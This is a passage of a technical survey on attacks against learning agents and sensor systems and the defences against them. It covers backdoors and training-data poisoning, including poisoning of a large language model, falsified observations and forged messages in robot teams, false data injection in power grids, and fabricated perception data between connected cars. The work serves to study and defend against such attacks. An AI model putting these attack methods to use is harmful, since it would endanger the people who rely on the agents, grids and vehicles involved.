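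One such error is harmless, but training takes thousands of steps, and the corrupt learners can push in the same direction at every step. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that does this. The corrupt learners estimate how much honest updates vary and keep their own just within that range. With a fifth of the learners corrupt, the attack cut an image classifier's accuracy by about half despite the defences then in use. It could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

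Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a rule can limit the damage in every round and still fail over time. They proposed that each learner send a running average of its recent updates. Averaging reduces the variation among honest updates, so a forged update can't differ as much from them without standing out. The server also clips any update that lies too far from the previous result. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, applied robust combination to reinforcement learning, with a guarantee that holds when fewer than half of the agents fail or attack.

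These defences are now old, and the remaining difficulty comes more from disagreement between honest agents than from the arithmetic. Robust rules favour updates that resemble one another. A robot in the only cold-storage building will send unusual updates because its floor really is different, and a strict rule will discard them along with the forgeries. A looser rule that keeps that robot's knowledge also lets an attacker's updates deviate just as far.

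Attackers can also split a backdoor among several agents. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes agents that learn from one another's policies without a server. Each malicious agent hides one piece of the backdoor in the policy it shares, and a benign agent that learns from all of them acquires the whole backdoor. A check that examines each policy separately may not find a complete backdoor.

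### Checking the data before training

Keeping false records out would make much of this unnecessary. Provenance, a reliable account of where each record came from and who has handled it, blocks the easiest ways to insert them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how easy this could be. Several large image collections were lists of web addresses, some of which had expired. For about 60 dollars, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 per cent of a major collection. The remedy is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each item when the list is made and reject anything that no longer matches. This detects later tampering, but not items that were false from the start.

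Filtering data by appearance catches careless attackers. A filter for incoherent text would probably remove the gibberish in the 250-document study, but a check for unusual values would miss the −1 in the aisle example, because it lies well inside the normal range. Re-running records is a better test in the second case. The attacker had to falsify every AA record, which is a quarter of the file if all joint actions are equally common, so an engineer who replays 20 random records in a trusted simulator has a 99.7 per cent chance of including at least one false record.

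Random checks like this work well against attacks that need many false records, including much of reward poisoning. They do little against 250 poisoned documents in a large training set. If documents average a thousand tokens (word fragments), the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 million of them, so roughly one in a million was poisoned. Someone who carefully read a million randomly chosen documents would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no poisoned ones.

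## What happens when agents are shown false observations, and which defences help?

A team of agents trained on clean data can still fail if an attacker falsifies what they observe after deployment. The attacker changes only the inputs to the agents' policies, not the policies themselves. Small changes are often enough, because a neural network may choose a different action when its input changes slightly.

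### Turning one agent against its team

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) presented what was, as far as they knew, the first attack of this kind on a cooperative team. Their attacker could alter the observations of a single unit in a StarCraft team trained with QMIX.

Making that unit err at random is a poor strategy because many wrong actions do the team little harm. Lin and colleagues therefore first looked for the action by the unit that would hurt the team most. They froze the teammates' policies and used reinforcement learning to train a stand-in for the unit, rewarding it more the worse the team did. They then altered the real unit's observation until its own policy chose the harmful action. They did this using gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the observation would alter the network's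 score for each action.

Both steps needed refinement. The victim's network scores some harmful actions so low that no small change to the observation will make them rank first, so the stand-in was penalised for picking actions that scored far below the victim's highest-scoring action. Changing a single number in the observation tended to raise or lower all the scores together, without changing their order. Changing two numbers at once made it easier to raise the target action's score while lowering the others.

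The team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to 0, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. Each observation had 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the attack changed them by a total of 8.3 on average. A simpler attack, which pushed the unit towards the action its own network scored lowest, left the team winning 7.3 per cent of its battles. To compute the gradients, however, an attacker needs the victim's parameters, or at least a good copy of its policy.

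The training algorithm can affect how badly such attacks hurt a team. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.05 to teams trained with QMIX and MAPPO. Without an attack, every team won at least 96 per cent of its battles. The attack cut QMIX's win rate to 9.4 per cent on one map and 0 on another, and MAPPO's to 65.6 and 31.3 per cent. The networks that choose the actions had the same structure under both algorithms, so Guo and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the part used only during training, such as the critic. The gaps between the algorithms are too wide to be luck, even with only 32 battles per result.

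Attackers can also plan their changes over time. The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) links each false observation to the ones before it. They report that it does about 3 per cent more damage to a single agent than earlier attacks that plan for long-term reward, which is a small gain for so much added complexity.

### Attacks that need little knowledge

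Few attackers will have a copy of the agents' policy. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied what attackers can do without access to the policy, the agents' actions, their rewards or the simulator.

Their first attack, Misalign, only requires an attacker who can read and alter the observations. It relies on the fact that cooperating agents tend to observe related things. If two robots can both see the same shelf, one robot's observation helps to predict the other's. The attacker records observations for a while and trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's. Then it searches for the changes that make these predictions as bad as possible:

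$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left\| f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i) \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s true observation, $o_{-i}$ is the other agents' observations, and $\delta$ is the change. The constraint means that no single number may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attack makes the agents' observations inconsistent with each other. For example, StarCraft units do best when they all fire at the weakest enemy, but after the attack each unit may observe a different enemy as the weakest.

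The second attack adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation without reading anything, and any two agents' patterns are perpendicular. Suppose two robots must intercept a target at (5, 5) and $\epsilon$ is 1. Adding (1, 1) to one observation and (1, −1) to the other sends the first robot to (6, 6) and the second to (6, 4). For larger teams, the patterns come from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus ones whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. The attacker needs to know the number of agents, how many numbers each observation contains and the range of those numbers.

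Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks in foraging, warehouse and StarCraft games. They compared these with a better-informed attacker who records both observations and actions and trains an imitation of the policy. In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, one of the two new attacks did at least as much damage as the better-informed attacker. On 2 of the 6 StarCraft tasks, Misalign came very close to an attack with full knowledge of the policy. A recording of 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare Misalign.

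Neither attack works everywhere. Misalign is somewhat less effective when the agents' views hardly overlap, because there is less to predict, and the Hadamard attack was barely better than random noise on three StarCraft tasks. Misalign's network also shows which agents to target, which helps an attacker who can reach only part of the team. The most valuable targets were the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from the others'. When the Hadamard attack targeted these agents instead of random ones, foraging teams lost a further 11.5 per cent of their clean return on average.

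A team under attack may also finish its job, but late. In one foraging task, episodes became 6 per cent longer with a budget of 0.1 and 285 per cent longer, nearly four times the normal length, with a budget of 0.75. A warehouse manager might miss such a delay by checking only whether each order eventually arrives, but would notice it by counting the orders completed each day. Andam and colleagues assumed that the attacker could alter observations and did not test any defences.

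### What should a team aim for?

In the formal version of the problem, agent $i$ receives $\tilde{o}_i = o_i + \delta_i$ instead of $o_i$ and draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid \tilde{o}_i)$. The attacker picks a new $\delta_i$ at every step, within the budget. The attack doesn't directly change the environment, so the reward still depends on its true state.

In ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning with full information, there is always a policy that is at least as good as any other from every starting state. Han, Su and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that a team facing false observations may have no such policy. A robust Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its worst case by changing only its own policy, may not exist either.

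For example, a warehouse robot reaches a junction where the shelf it needs is on the left in some episodes and on the right in others, and an attacker can make either layout look like the other. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. A robot that follows its sensor can earn 0 in both layouts if the attacker disguises each one. Always turning left guarantees 1 when the shelf is on the left but earns 0 otherwise, and always turning right does the reverse. No policy can match both guarantees, because the robot would have to turn correctly in each layout without being able to tell them apart.

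Han and colleagues therefore average over the starting states before looking for the best policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\,V_{\pi,\nu}(s_0)\,\right]$$

Let $V_{\pi,\nu}(s_0)$ be the expected return from state $s_0$ when the team follows the joint policy $\pi$ and the attacker falsifies observations by the rule $\nu$. One defence is to choose the policy that maximises this return, averaged over starting states, under the worst possible attack. Han and colleagues proved that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. Suppose a robot scores 1 for turning towards a shelf and 0 otherwise, and the attacker can hide which side the shelf is on. If the shelf is on the left in 70 per cent of episodes, the robot's best policy is always to turn left, which scores 0.7 on average. But it then fails every time the shelf is on the right, even when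 nobody attacks.

The junction is an extreme case because the attacker can hide the one fact that matters. An attacker with a small budget usually leaves the true and false situations distinguishable, so the agents have enough information to act well but must be trained to use it.

### Training agents on false observations

The most direct defence is to include false observations in training. The trainer takes a share of the agents' observations, computes a harmful change to each within the budget, and updates the policy on the altered versions. The agents gradually learn to treat an empty cell as empty even when it reads 0.2 instead of 0.

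A second method penalises the policy for changing its mind. The trainer compares the probabilities that the policy gives to each action at $o$ and at $o + \delta$, looks for the $\delta$ that makes them differ most, and adds the difference to the training loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o+\delta)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Suppose a robot given a clean observation goes forward with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. If the worst false observation changes these probabilities to 0.5 each, the penalty is about 0.37. If it only changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.04. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach for single agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against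 Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), and proved that the size of such differences bounds how much return an attacker can take away.

The penalty needs a careful weight, because a robot that goes forward whatever it observes has a penalty of 0 but is useless. The penalty also ignores the consequences of an error. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a deep valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is the better choice with clear vision, but the wide one is better in fog because a small misstep there does no harm. A perfectly consistent policy can still choose the narrow bridge in fog.

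An agent can learn that kind of caution only by training against an attacker that also plans ahead. The trainer usually holds the agent fixed while the attacker learns to lower the agent's long-term return, then holds the attacker fixed while the agent learns to cope, and repeats. This roughly doubles the experience that training requires. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker. Because the attacker's gain is exactly the agent's loss, they can find the worst false observations by reversing the sign of the agent's own value estimates. Their method is for a single agent, and an attacker targeting a team has many more combinations of false observations to search.

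### Voting with added noise

Training can make an agent harder to mislead, but alone it does not guarantee resistance to untested attacks. Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate, a proof that the decision cannot change while the corruption stays within a stated limit. It is applied to a policy that has already been trained. The system makes many copies of the observation, adds independent random noise to each, runs the policy on every copy and takes the most common action.

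Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* how large a change this vote can withstand. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and $p$ the probability that the policy picks the leading action on a noisy copy. A false observation at distance $\|\delta\|$ from the true one shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, it lowers the leading action's share to

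$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The action keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so the decision is safe for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could lower the leading action's share from 90 to about 75 per cent, but the action would still win the vote. A change of length 0.64 could lower the share to one half, so the guarantee ends there. More noise increases $R$ if $p$ stays the same, but $p$ usually falls because the noise obscures the observation and the votes spread across more actions.

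The system cannot measure $p$ exactly, so it has to use a cautious estimate from a limited number of copies. The many runs also slow every decision. Each certificate covers one decision by one agent and has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, a team of four robots that each make 64 decisions per episode could have at least one faulty certificate in as many as a quarter of its episodes.

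### Four robots on a small grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines these ideas for a team. Four simulated robots have 64 steps to reach their separate goals on an 8×8 grid with about a tenth of its cells blocked. Each robot observes the 5×5 patch around it in three layers, which mark the obstacles, the other robots and a hint towards its goal. All four run the same policy. Every number in a clean observation is 0 or 1, so a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker raise an empty cell's value to as much as 0.2 or lower an occupied cell's to as little as 0.8.

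The first training recipe starts from an ordinary team and attacks 30 per cent of the observations in each training batch. The attacks target a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. When Ahmed let the attacker follow the learning policy instead, the robots soon stopped exploring and settled on fixed responses. The recipe also uses the penalty on changed action probabilities, and a version of it for random changes that takes less compute. The main penalty starts at zero and grows, so that the robots learn the task first. The trainer keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack, whereas trainers usually keep the one with the highest reward without attacks.

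The second recipe starts from the best result of the first and adds a term that favours policies with a larger smoothing radius, computed on the situations the robots encounter during training.

Ahmed tested the teams in 21 settings, which covered two gradient attacks and three kinds of random sensor noise at several strengths. The attacks used the gradients of the policy under test, so attacks on the defended teams were designed against those teams' own policies. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

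| Training | No attack | Average of 21 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| First recipe | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Second recipe | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

The protection barely reduced clean performance. Ahmed repeated the second recipe's final stage three times, and the results in the worst setting were 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 per cent. All three runs beat the first recipe, though they all started from the same trained team.

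The figure of 2.5 per cent needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with a separate check. Ahmed attributes the figure to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20. In the check, a ten-step attack with the same budget, repeated from five random starting points, still left 72.5 per cent of the ordinary team's robots reaching their goals, although more steps and starting points normally make an attack stronger. The second recipe raised that share to 82.5 per cent and, with a budget of 0.30, raised it from 42.5 to 75.8 per cent. These gains are probably a better guide to the benefit than the rise from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent.

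The certificate is much weaker than the success rates. It covers the smoothed policy, which votes over noisy copies, but the robots in the table use the plain policy. Ahmed didn't deploy the smoothed version because the noise cut clean success to about 65 per cent. The average certified radius for the second recipe was only 0.141. This radius limits the total length of the change, whereas the attacker's budget limits each number separately. Changing all 75 numbers in an observation by 0.2 produces a change of length $0.2\sqrt{75} \approx 1.73$, about twelve times the average radius. So even for the smoothed policy, the certificate gives little assurance against the attacks in the test.

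Training for a larger radius can make a policy perform worse. Ahmed also trained a new policy to imitate a robust one, with a large radius as the goal. The average radius rose to 0.207, close to the maximum of about 0.22 possible with 500 noisy copies and noise of 0.10. But success fell to 57.5 per cent on clean observations and to 0.8 per cent in the worst setting, because the new policy reached situations that its teacher's examples did not cover, where its smoothness did not help.

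These results all come from 8×8 grids with four robots, and Ahmed makes no claim about larger maps or teams. Congestion should be worse on a crowded floor, where one wrong turn blocks more robots, but a larger floor may offer more routes around a blockage.

### Practising with broken teamwork

An attacker might falsify an observation by hiding a teammate altogether instead of slightly changing the numbers, and training on small changes does not prepare an agent for this. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams to keep working when their members can no longer observe one another.

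At the start of each training episode, the method splits the team at random into a smaller and a larger group. It then works out which numbers in an agent's observation reveal most about the other group's actions. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a teammate is equally likely to go left or right and one number in the observation gives away which, that number carries one bit of information about the teammate. The robot's own battery level would normally carry none. The attack sets the most informative numbers to zero, so the two groups become more or less invisible to each other.

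With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least connected to what the larger group is doing. In the StarCraft battles, this often meant retreating. The probability rises once the team wins at least 80 per cent of the time, so training gets harder as the team improves.

The table compares ordinary QMIX teams with teams that had this training. Each cell gives the success rate first without an attack and then under the interaction-breaking attack.

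| Task | Ordinary training | Interaction-breaking training |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 identical units | 92.8% → 7.3% | 99.3% → 88.4% |
| StarCraft, 10 units of three types | 98.6% → 0% | 99.7% → 88.7% |
| StarCraft, 5 Protoss units, varied line-ups | 54.7% → 5.4% | 77.2% → 50.4% |
| Foraging, 10 agents | 97% → 56% | 96% → 95% |

Lee and colleagues trained and tested these teams on the same family of attack, with different random seeds, so the right-hand column shows the method under its most favourable conditions. The attack also changes actions, so the results don't isolate the effect of false observations. Teams trained against a different attack sometimes did better against that attack, which raises the question of whether robustness transfers between kinds of corruption.

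A test without an attacker is in some ways more persuasive. Lee and colleagues removed one unit at random from the team of eight. Ordinary teams won 13.3 per cent of these battles, and teams with interaction-breaking training won 87 per cent. Recordings of attacked battles suggest why. In teams with that training, a healthier unit moved forward to hold the line when another was in trouble. In the team of ten, when the attack drove the healing unit away, damaged units went to it for repairs and then returned to the fight. Ordinary training rarely produced these habits, presumably because the healer had always come to the damaged units.

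When Lee and colleagues made gradient-based changes to the same numbers instead of blanking them out, the team of eight won less than half as many battles with a unit missing. Agents can still rely on a false reading that varies with the true value, so they never have to learn to do without it.

### False messages

Messages from teammates are also part of an agent's observation, but here the attacker is limited in how many messages it can forge, not in how much it can change each one. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023) designed a defence around this limit in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*. They train a policy to act on the agent's own observation and a small random selection of $k$ messages. Once deployed, the agent runs this policy on many different selections and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number. A forged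 message can only influence the runs that include it.

Suppose a robot receives nine messages, two of them forged, and the attacker may write anything in those two. The share of selections without a forgery depends on $k$:

| Messages per selection | Possible selections | Selections without a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| 2 | 36 | 21 (58%) |
| 3 | 84 | 35 (42%) |

With pairs of messages, 15 of the 36 selections contain a forgery, so any action with at least 16 votes has the support of at least one selection without a forgery. This doesn't prove that the decision is unchanged, because selections without forgeries can disagree. To guarantee an unchanged decision, the leading action must be more than 30 votes ahead when no message is forged, since the attacker can move 15 of its votes to a rival. If all 36 selections agree when no message is forged, the action still wins by 21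 to 15 after the attacker moves those votes.

With three messages per selection, most votes are based on at least one forgery and could outnumber the votes without one. Single-message selections give the best protection, but then no vote can combine what two teammates know. A robot that needs one message about aisle seven and another about aisle eight to plan its route will plan badly from either alone. The defence also assumes that the robot's own observation is true. If it is false, it enters every vote, and adding more selections won't help.

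The vote treats all teammates as equally suspect, even one that has misled the team ten times. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lets agents learn whom to trust. In its model, the compromised agents, if any, are chosen at random at the start of an episode, and the others don't know which they are. Each agent holds a belief about which teammates are compromised, updates it from what it observes, and chooses its actions accordingly. The compromised agents do harm through their actions, but the same reasoning works for messages that the receiver can later check.

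Take a teammate that is compromised with probability 10 per cent. Suppose an honest robot gives a misleading message 5 per cent of the time, through ordinary sensor error, and a compromised one does so half the time. After one misleading message, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

and after a second in a row the probability is about 0.92. The robot can cooperate fully at first, hedge after one bad message and ignore the teammate after two. A team that always prepares for a traitor has to hedge all the time, which wastes effort whenever everyone is honest.

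Li, Guo and colleagues proved that their version of the game has an equilibrium, in which every agent does as well as it can given its current beliefs and the worst behaviour of compromised members. They tested the method in a simple matrix game, a foraging task and StarCraft, and report that it also withstood attacks on observations.

A patient attacker can exploit beliefs of this kind. If the compromised teammate in the example sends ten accurate messages first, the robot's suspicion falls from 10 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. One misleading message then raises it only to about 0.2 per cent, and the robot follows that message. The calculation assumes that a compromised robot misleads half the time from the beginning, which a clever attacker won't do. A designer could stop suspicion from ever falling below a set level, for example 5 per cent, so that one bad message still raises it substantially.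 The drawback is that the robot never completely trusts honest teammates.

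## What happens when sensor feeds are forged or fail?

A system with several sensors can compare their readings and look for disagreement. Power grids, aircraft and connected cars depend on such comparisons. The comparisons work well when one sensor fails by itself, but less well when an attacker makes several false readings agree, or when one cause, such as ice or a radio jammer, corrupts every sensor of the same type.

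### How disagreement raises an alarm

The control centre of a power grid cannot measure everything it needs to know. It collects meter readings and uses them to estimate the grid's state, a list of numbers that determines how much power flows along each line. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings can be checked against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual simplified model:

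$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ is the state, the matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state, and $e$ is ordinary meter error. The estimate is the state that fits the readings best, with accurate meters counting for more:

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

$W$ contains the weights. The residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the difference between the actual readings and those implied by the estimate. The control centre raises an alarm when the residual's length exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

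Suppose three equally accurate meters measure $x$, $y$ and $x + y$, and read 2, 3 and 5. The state (2, 3) fits these readings exactly, so the residual is 0. If an attacker adds (1, 0, 0), the readings become 3, 3 and 5, which no state fits exactly. The closest fit is $x = y \approx 2.67$, which leaves a residual of length 0.58. If each meter's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.2 gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean readings, and the residual from the attack is well above that threshold.

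A lower threshold would catch smaller errors but raise more false alarms. The system could instead accumulate evidence over many readings, but the alarm would then come later. Dán describes this trade-off as detecting an attack as early as possible while keeping false alarms a minimum time apart.

The alarm in this example doesn't identify the bad meter. The readings 3, 3 and 5 fit a true state of (2, 3) with a false first reading, (3, 2) with a false second reading, or (3, 3) with a false third reading.

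### False data that agrees with itself

If the attacker adds (1, 0, 1) instead, the readings become 3, 3 and 6, which are consistent with each other. The control centre concludes that $x$ is 3 when it is really 2, and the residual is still 0.

This is a false data injection attack, which Liu, Ning and Reiter first presented in 2009. The attacker chooses any error $c$ that it wants in the estimated state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

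$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't help.

With $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always build such an attack. In the example, $m - n$ is 1, so any two meters are enough. Real grids can be easier targets than this rule suggests, because most meters depend on only a few state variables. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that 10 meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

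The same algebra suggests that an operator can defend the system by protecting enough meters to determine the state on their own. Every false state will then contradict at least one protected reading. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough.

The attack also requires a lot of knowledge and access. $H$ depends on which lines are in service, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, so normally only the control centre knows it. Many meters are in guarded substations. The simple linear model is also less accurate for large grids. People usually look at the estimate before acting, so an experienced operator may notice something odd, but a controller that acts on the estimate automatically removes this check.

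### Why half is the limit

Detecting an attack is useful, but it would be better to recover the true state despite it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible for a system that changes over time:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, $C$ describes what the sensors measure, and $e^{(t)}$ is what the attacker adds to the measurements. The attacker can make $e^{(t)}$ arbitrarily large, but its entries are 0 for every sensor the attacker does not control.

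They proved that a system can recover from attacks on any $q$ sensors after $T$ steps if and only if

$$\left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q$$

for every nonzero $z$. The vector $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and $\mathrm{supp}$ lists the sensors whose readings would differ between them. So any two states must produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors at some point during the $T$ steps.

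Suppose only four sensors can distinguish state P from state Q. An attacker who controls two of them can make those two support the wrong state. The reports are then tied, and no rule for combining them can reliably identify the true state. An attacker who controls half or more of all the sensors can always create such a tie.

With $p$ sensors, a system can therefore correct at most $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$ attacked sensors, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is one out of four, and two out of five or six. Almost all linear systems (in the mathematical sense of "almost all") reach this maximum, but a real system may not, for instance if only two of its sensors depend on a particular part of the state.

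Observing a system over time can resolve a tie that one set of readings cannot. In the three-meter example, suppose that at each step the new $x$ is the old $x + y$ and the new $y$ is the old $x$. The true state goes from (2, 3) to (5, 2). An attacker who controls only the first meter makes the readings 3, 3, 5 and then 6, 2, 7. From the first set of readings alone, any of the three meters could be the false one. But if the second were false, the state would have gone from (3, 2) to (5, 3), and the third meter would read 8 instead of 7. If the third were false, the state would have gone from (3, 3) to (6, 3), and the second meter would read 3 instead of 2. Only a false first meter fits both sets of readings.

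The result holds only if the system is linear, its model is exactly right, the honest sensors have no noise, and the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues argue that the last condition is realistic when capturing a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. A system with more prior information, such as that a certain quantity can never be negative, may rule out some false states and do better. A group whose members exchange reports without a shared list of readings may do worse.

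The ideal method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain all the readings, but this can take impractically long for a large system. A faster method minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead, though it may correct fewer attacks. Controlling the system directly, without first estimating its state, doesn't avoid the limit on how many attacks can be corrected. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if some controller can stabilise the system despite the attacked sensors, it must also be possible to recover the state.

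### Cars that share sensor data

Connected cars can exchange sensor data to detect objects hidden behind a truck or around a corner. They may send raw lidar points, features (intermediate numbers a neural network computes from those points) or a list of boxes around detected objects. The receiving car combines this with its own data, and its driving software acts on the result.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), published at USENIX Security 2024, examines what one malicious participant can do. The attacker controls a car that belongs to the network, so its messages carry valid signatures and encryption offers no protection. To add a vehicle to another car's view, the attacker calculates where laser beams would have hit it and sends those points. To erase one, it replaces the real points with a shape that the detector doesn't recognise.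 If the cars share features instead of raw lidar points, the attacker uses the neural network's gradients to find changes with the same effect. It prepares each forgery from the previous lidar frame so that the message arrives on time.

The researchers tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars. The table also shows how often their defence detected the attack.

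| Shared data | Adding a vehicle: success | Detected | Erasing a vehicle: success | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86.0% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Features | 90.0% | 83.4% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Finished boxes | 98.7% | 80.8% | 0.3% | – |

The test for adding a vehicle was lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the chosen location counted as success. The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the aggregation rule. If a receiver accepts every reported box, an attacker can easily add a false vehicle but cannot erase a real one that an honest car reports. Requiring two reports for each object would stop a single attacker from adding a vehicle, but the receiver would also ignore a pedestrian whom only one car can detect.

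The researchers also replayed the attacks on recordings from three real cars at a test track, with Baidu's Apollo driving software making decisions without a driver. In one scenario, the software stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle during a merge, and the software reported a collision.

#### Comparing occupied and free space

In a defence called CAD, each car shares a map that marks the space around it as occupied, free or unknown. If a vehicle is detected where another car's lidar shows free space, the detection is probably false. An occupied patch of road with no detected object suggests that someone has erased one. When maps conflict, the receiving car trusts its own.

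Zhang, Jin and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5 per cent with 3 per cent false alarms, but the rates for individual attacks in their table are all between 81 and 84 per cent. The lower figures are probably a safer guide for simulated traffic. The false alarm rate varied by attack and reached 5.6 per cent when the attacker erased vehicles from raw lidar data.

CAD needs at least one honest car with a view of the affected area. Honest maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9 per cent within 10 metres. Timing matters more, because moving vehicles appear in different places on maps made at different moments. CAD therefore shifts each map to a common time. When the researchers added timing errors and switched off this correction, CAD detected only 35 per cent of false objects and 15 per cent of missing ones, compared with 60 and 40 per cent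 with the correction on.

#### Consensus over random subsets

A car can also look for a group of partners that contains no attacker. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, which runs the car's detector first on the car's own data, then again with data from a random subset of partners added. If the two results differ too much, it discards that subset and tries another. If every attempt fails, the car relies on its own sensors.

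Let $\eta$ be the share of attackers, $s$ the number of partners in a subset and $N$ the number of attempts. The probability of finding at least one subset without an attacker is

$$p = 1 - \left[1 - (1-\eta)^s\right]^N$$

With 20 per cent attackers and five partners per subset, 12 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of success. Larger subsets give a better view but take more attempts. If $\eta$ is unknown, the car starts with all its partners and moves to smaller subsets when the results disagree.

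The formula treats each partner in a subset as an independent draw, which is accurate only in large groups. Suppose there are five partners, one of them malicious, and the car samples subsets of four. The formula gives each attempt a 41 per cent chance of avoiding the attacker and calls for nine attempts. But only one of the five possible subsets excludes the attacker, so the true chance is 20 per cent, and nine random attempts succeed only 87 per cent of the time. With so few partners, trying all five subsets once is simpler.

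Cars collaborate to find objects that their own sensors miss, so the combined result should differ from a car's individual result. When ROBOSAC compares the two, it has to allow some difference, so it can miss a small forgery.

#### Small shifts and false blame

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, exploit this kind of allowance. Their attack shifts a real vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre in each frame, without adding or erasing anything. The victim's tracking software follows the false positions, and its prediction software treats them as a lane change. The shifts produced about 1.4 metres of tracking error and then 3 to 5 metres of error in the predicted path.

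The older defences detected few of these shifts. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, and the shifted vehicle overlaps most of its true position. CAD caught 5 to 13 per cent of the attacks with its threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms. Two defences that compare features caught 5 to 8 per cent. An alarm triggered at random 5 per cent of the time would catch 5 per cent, so these defences are close to useless against such shifts.

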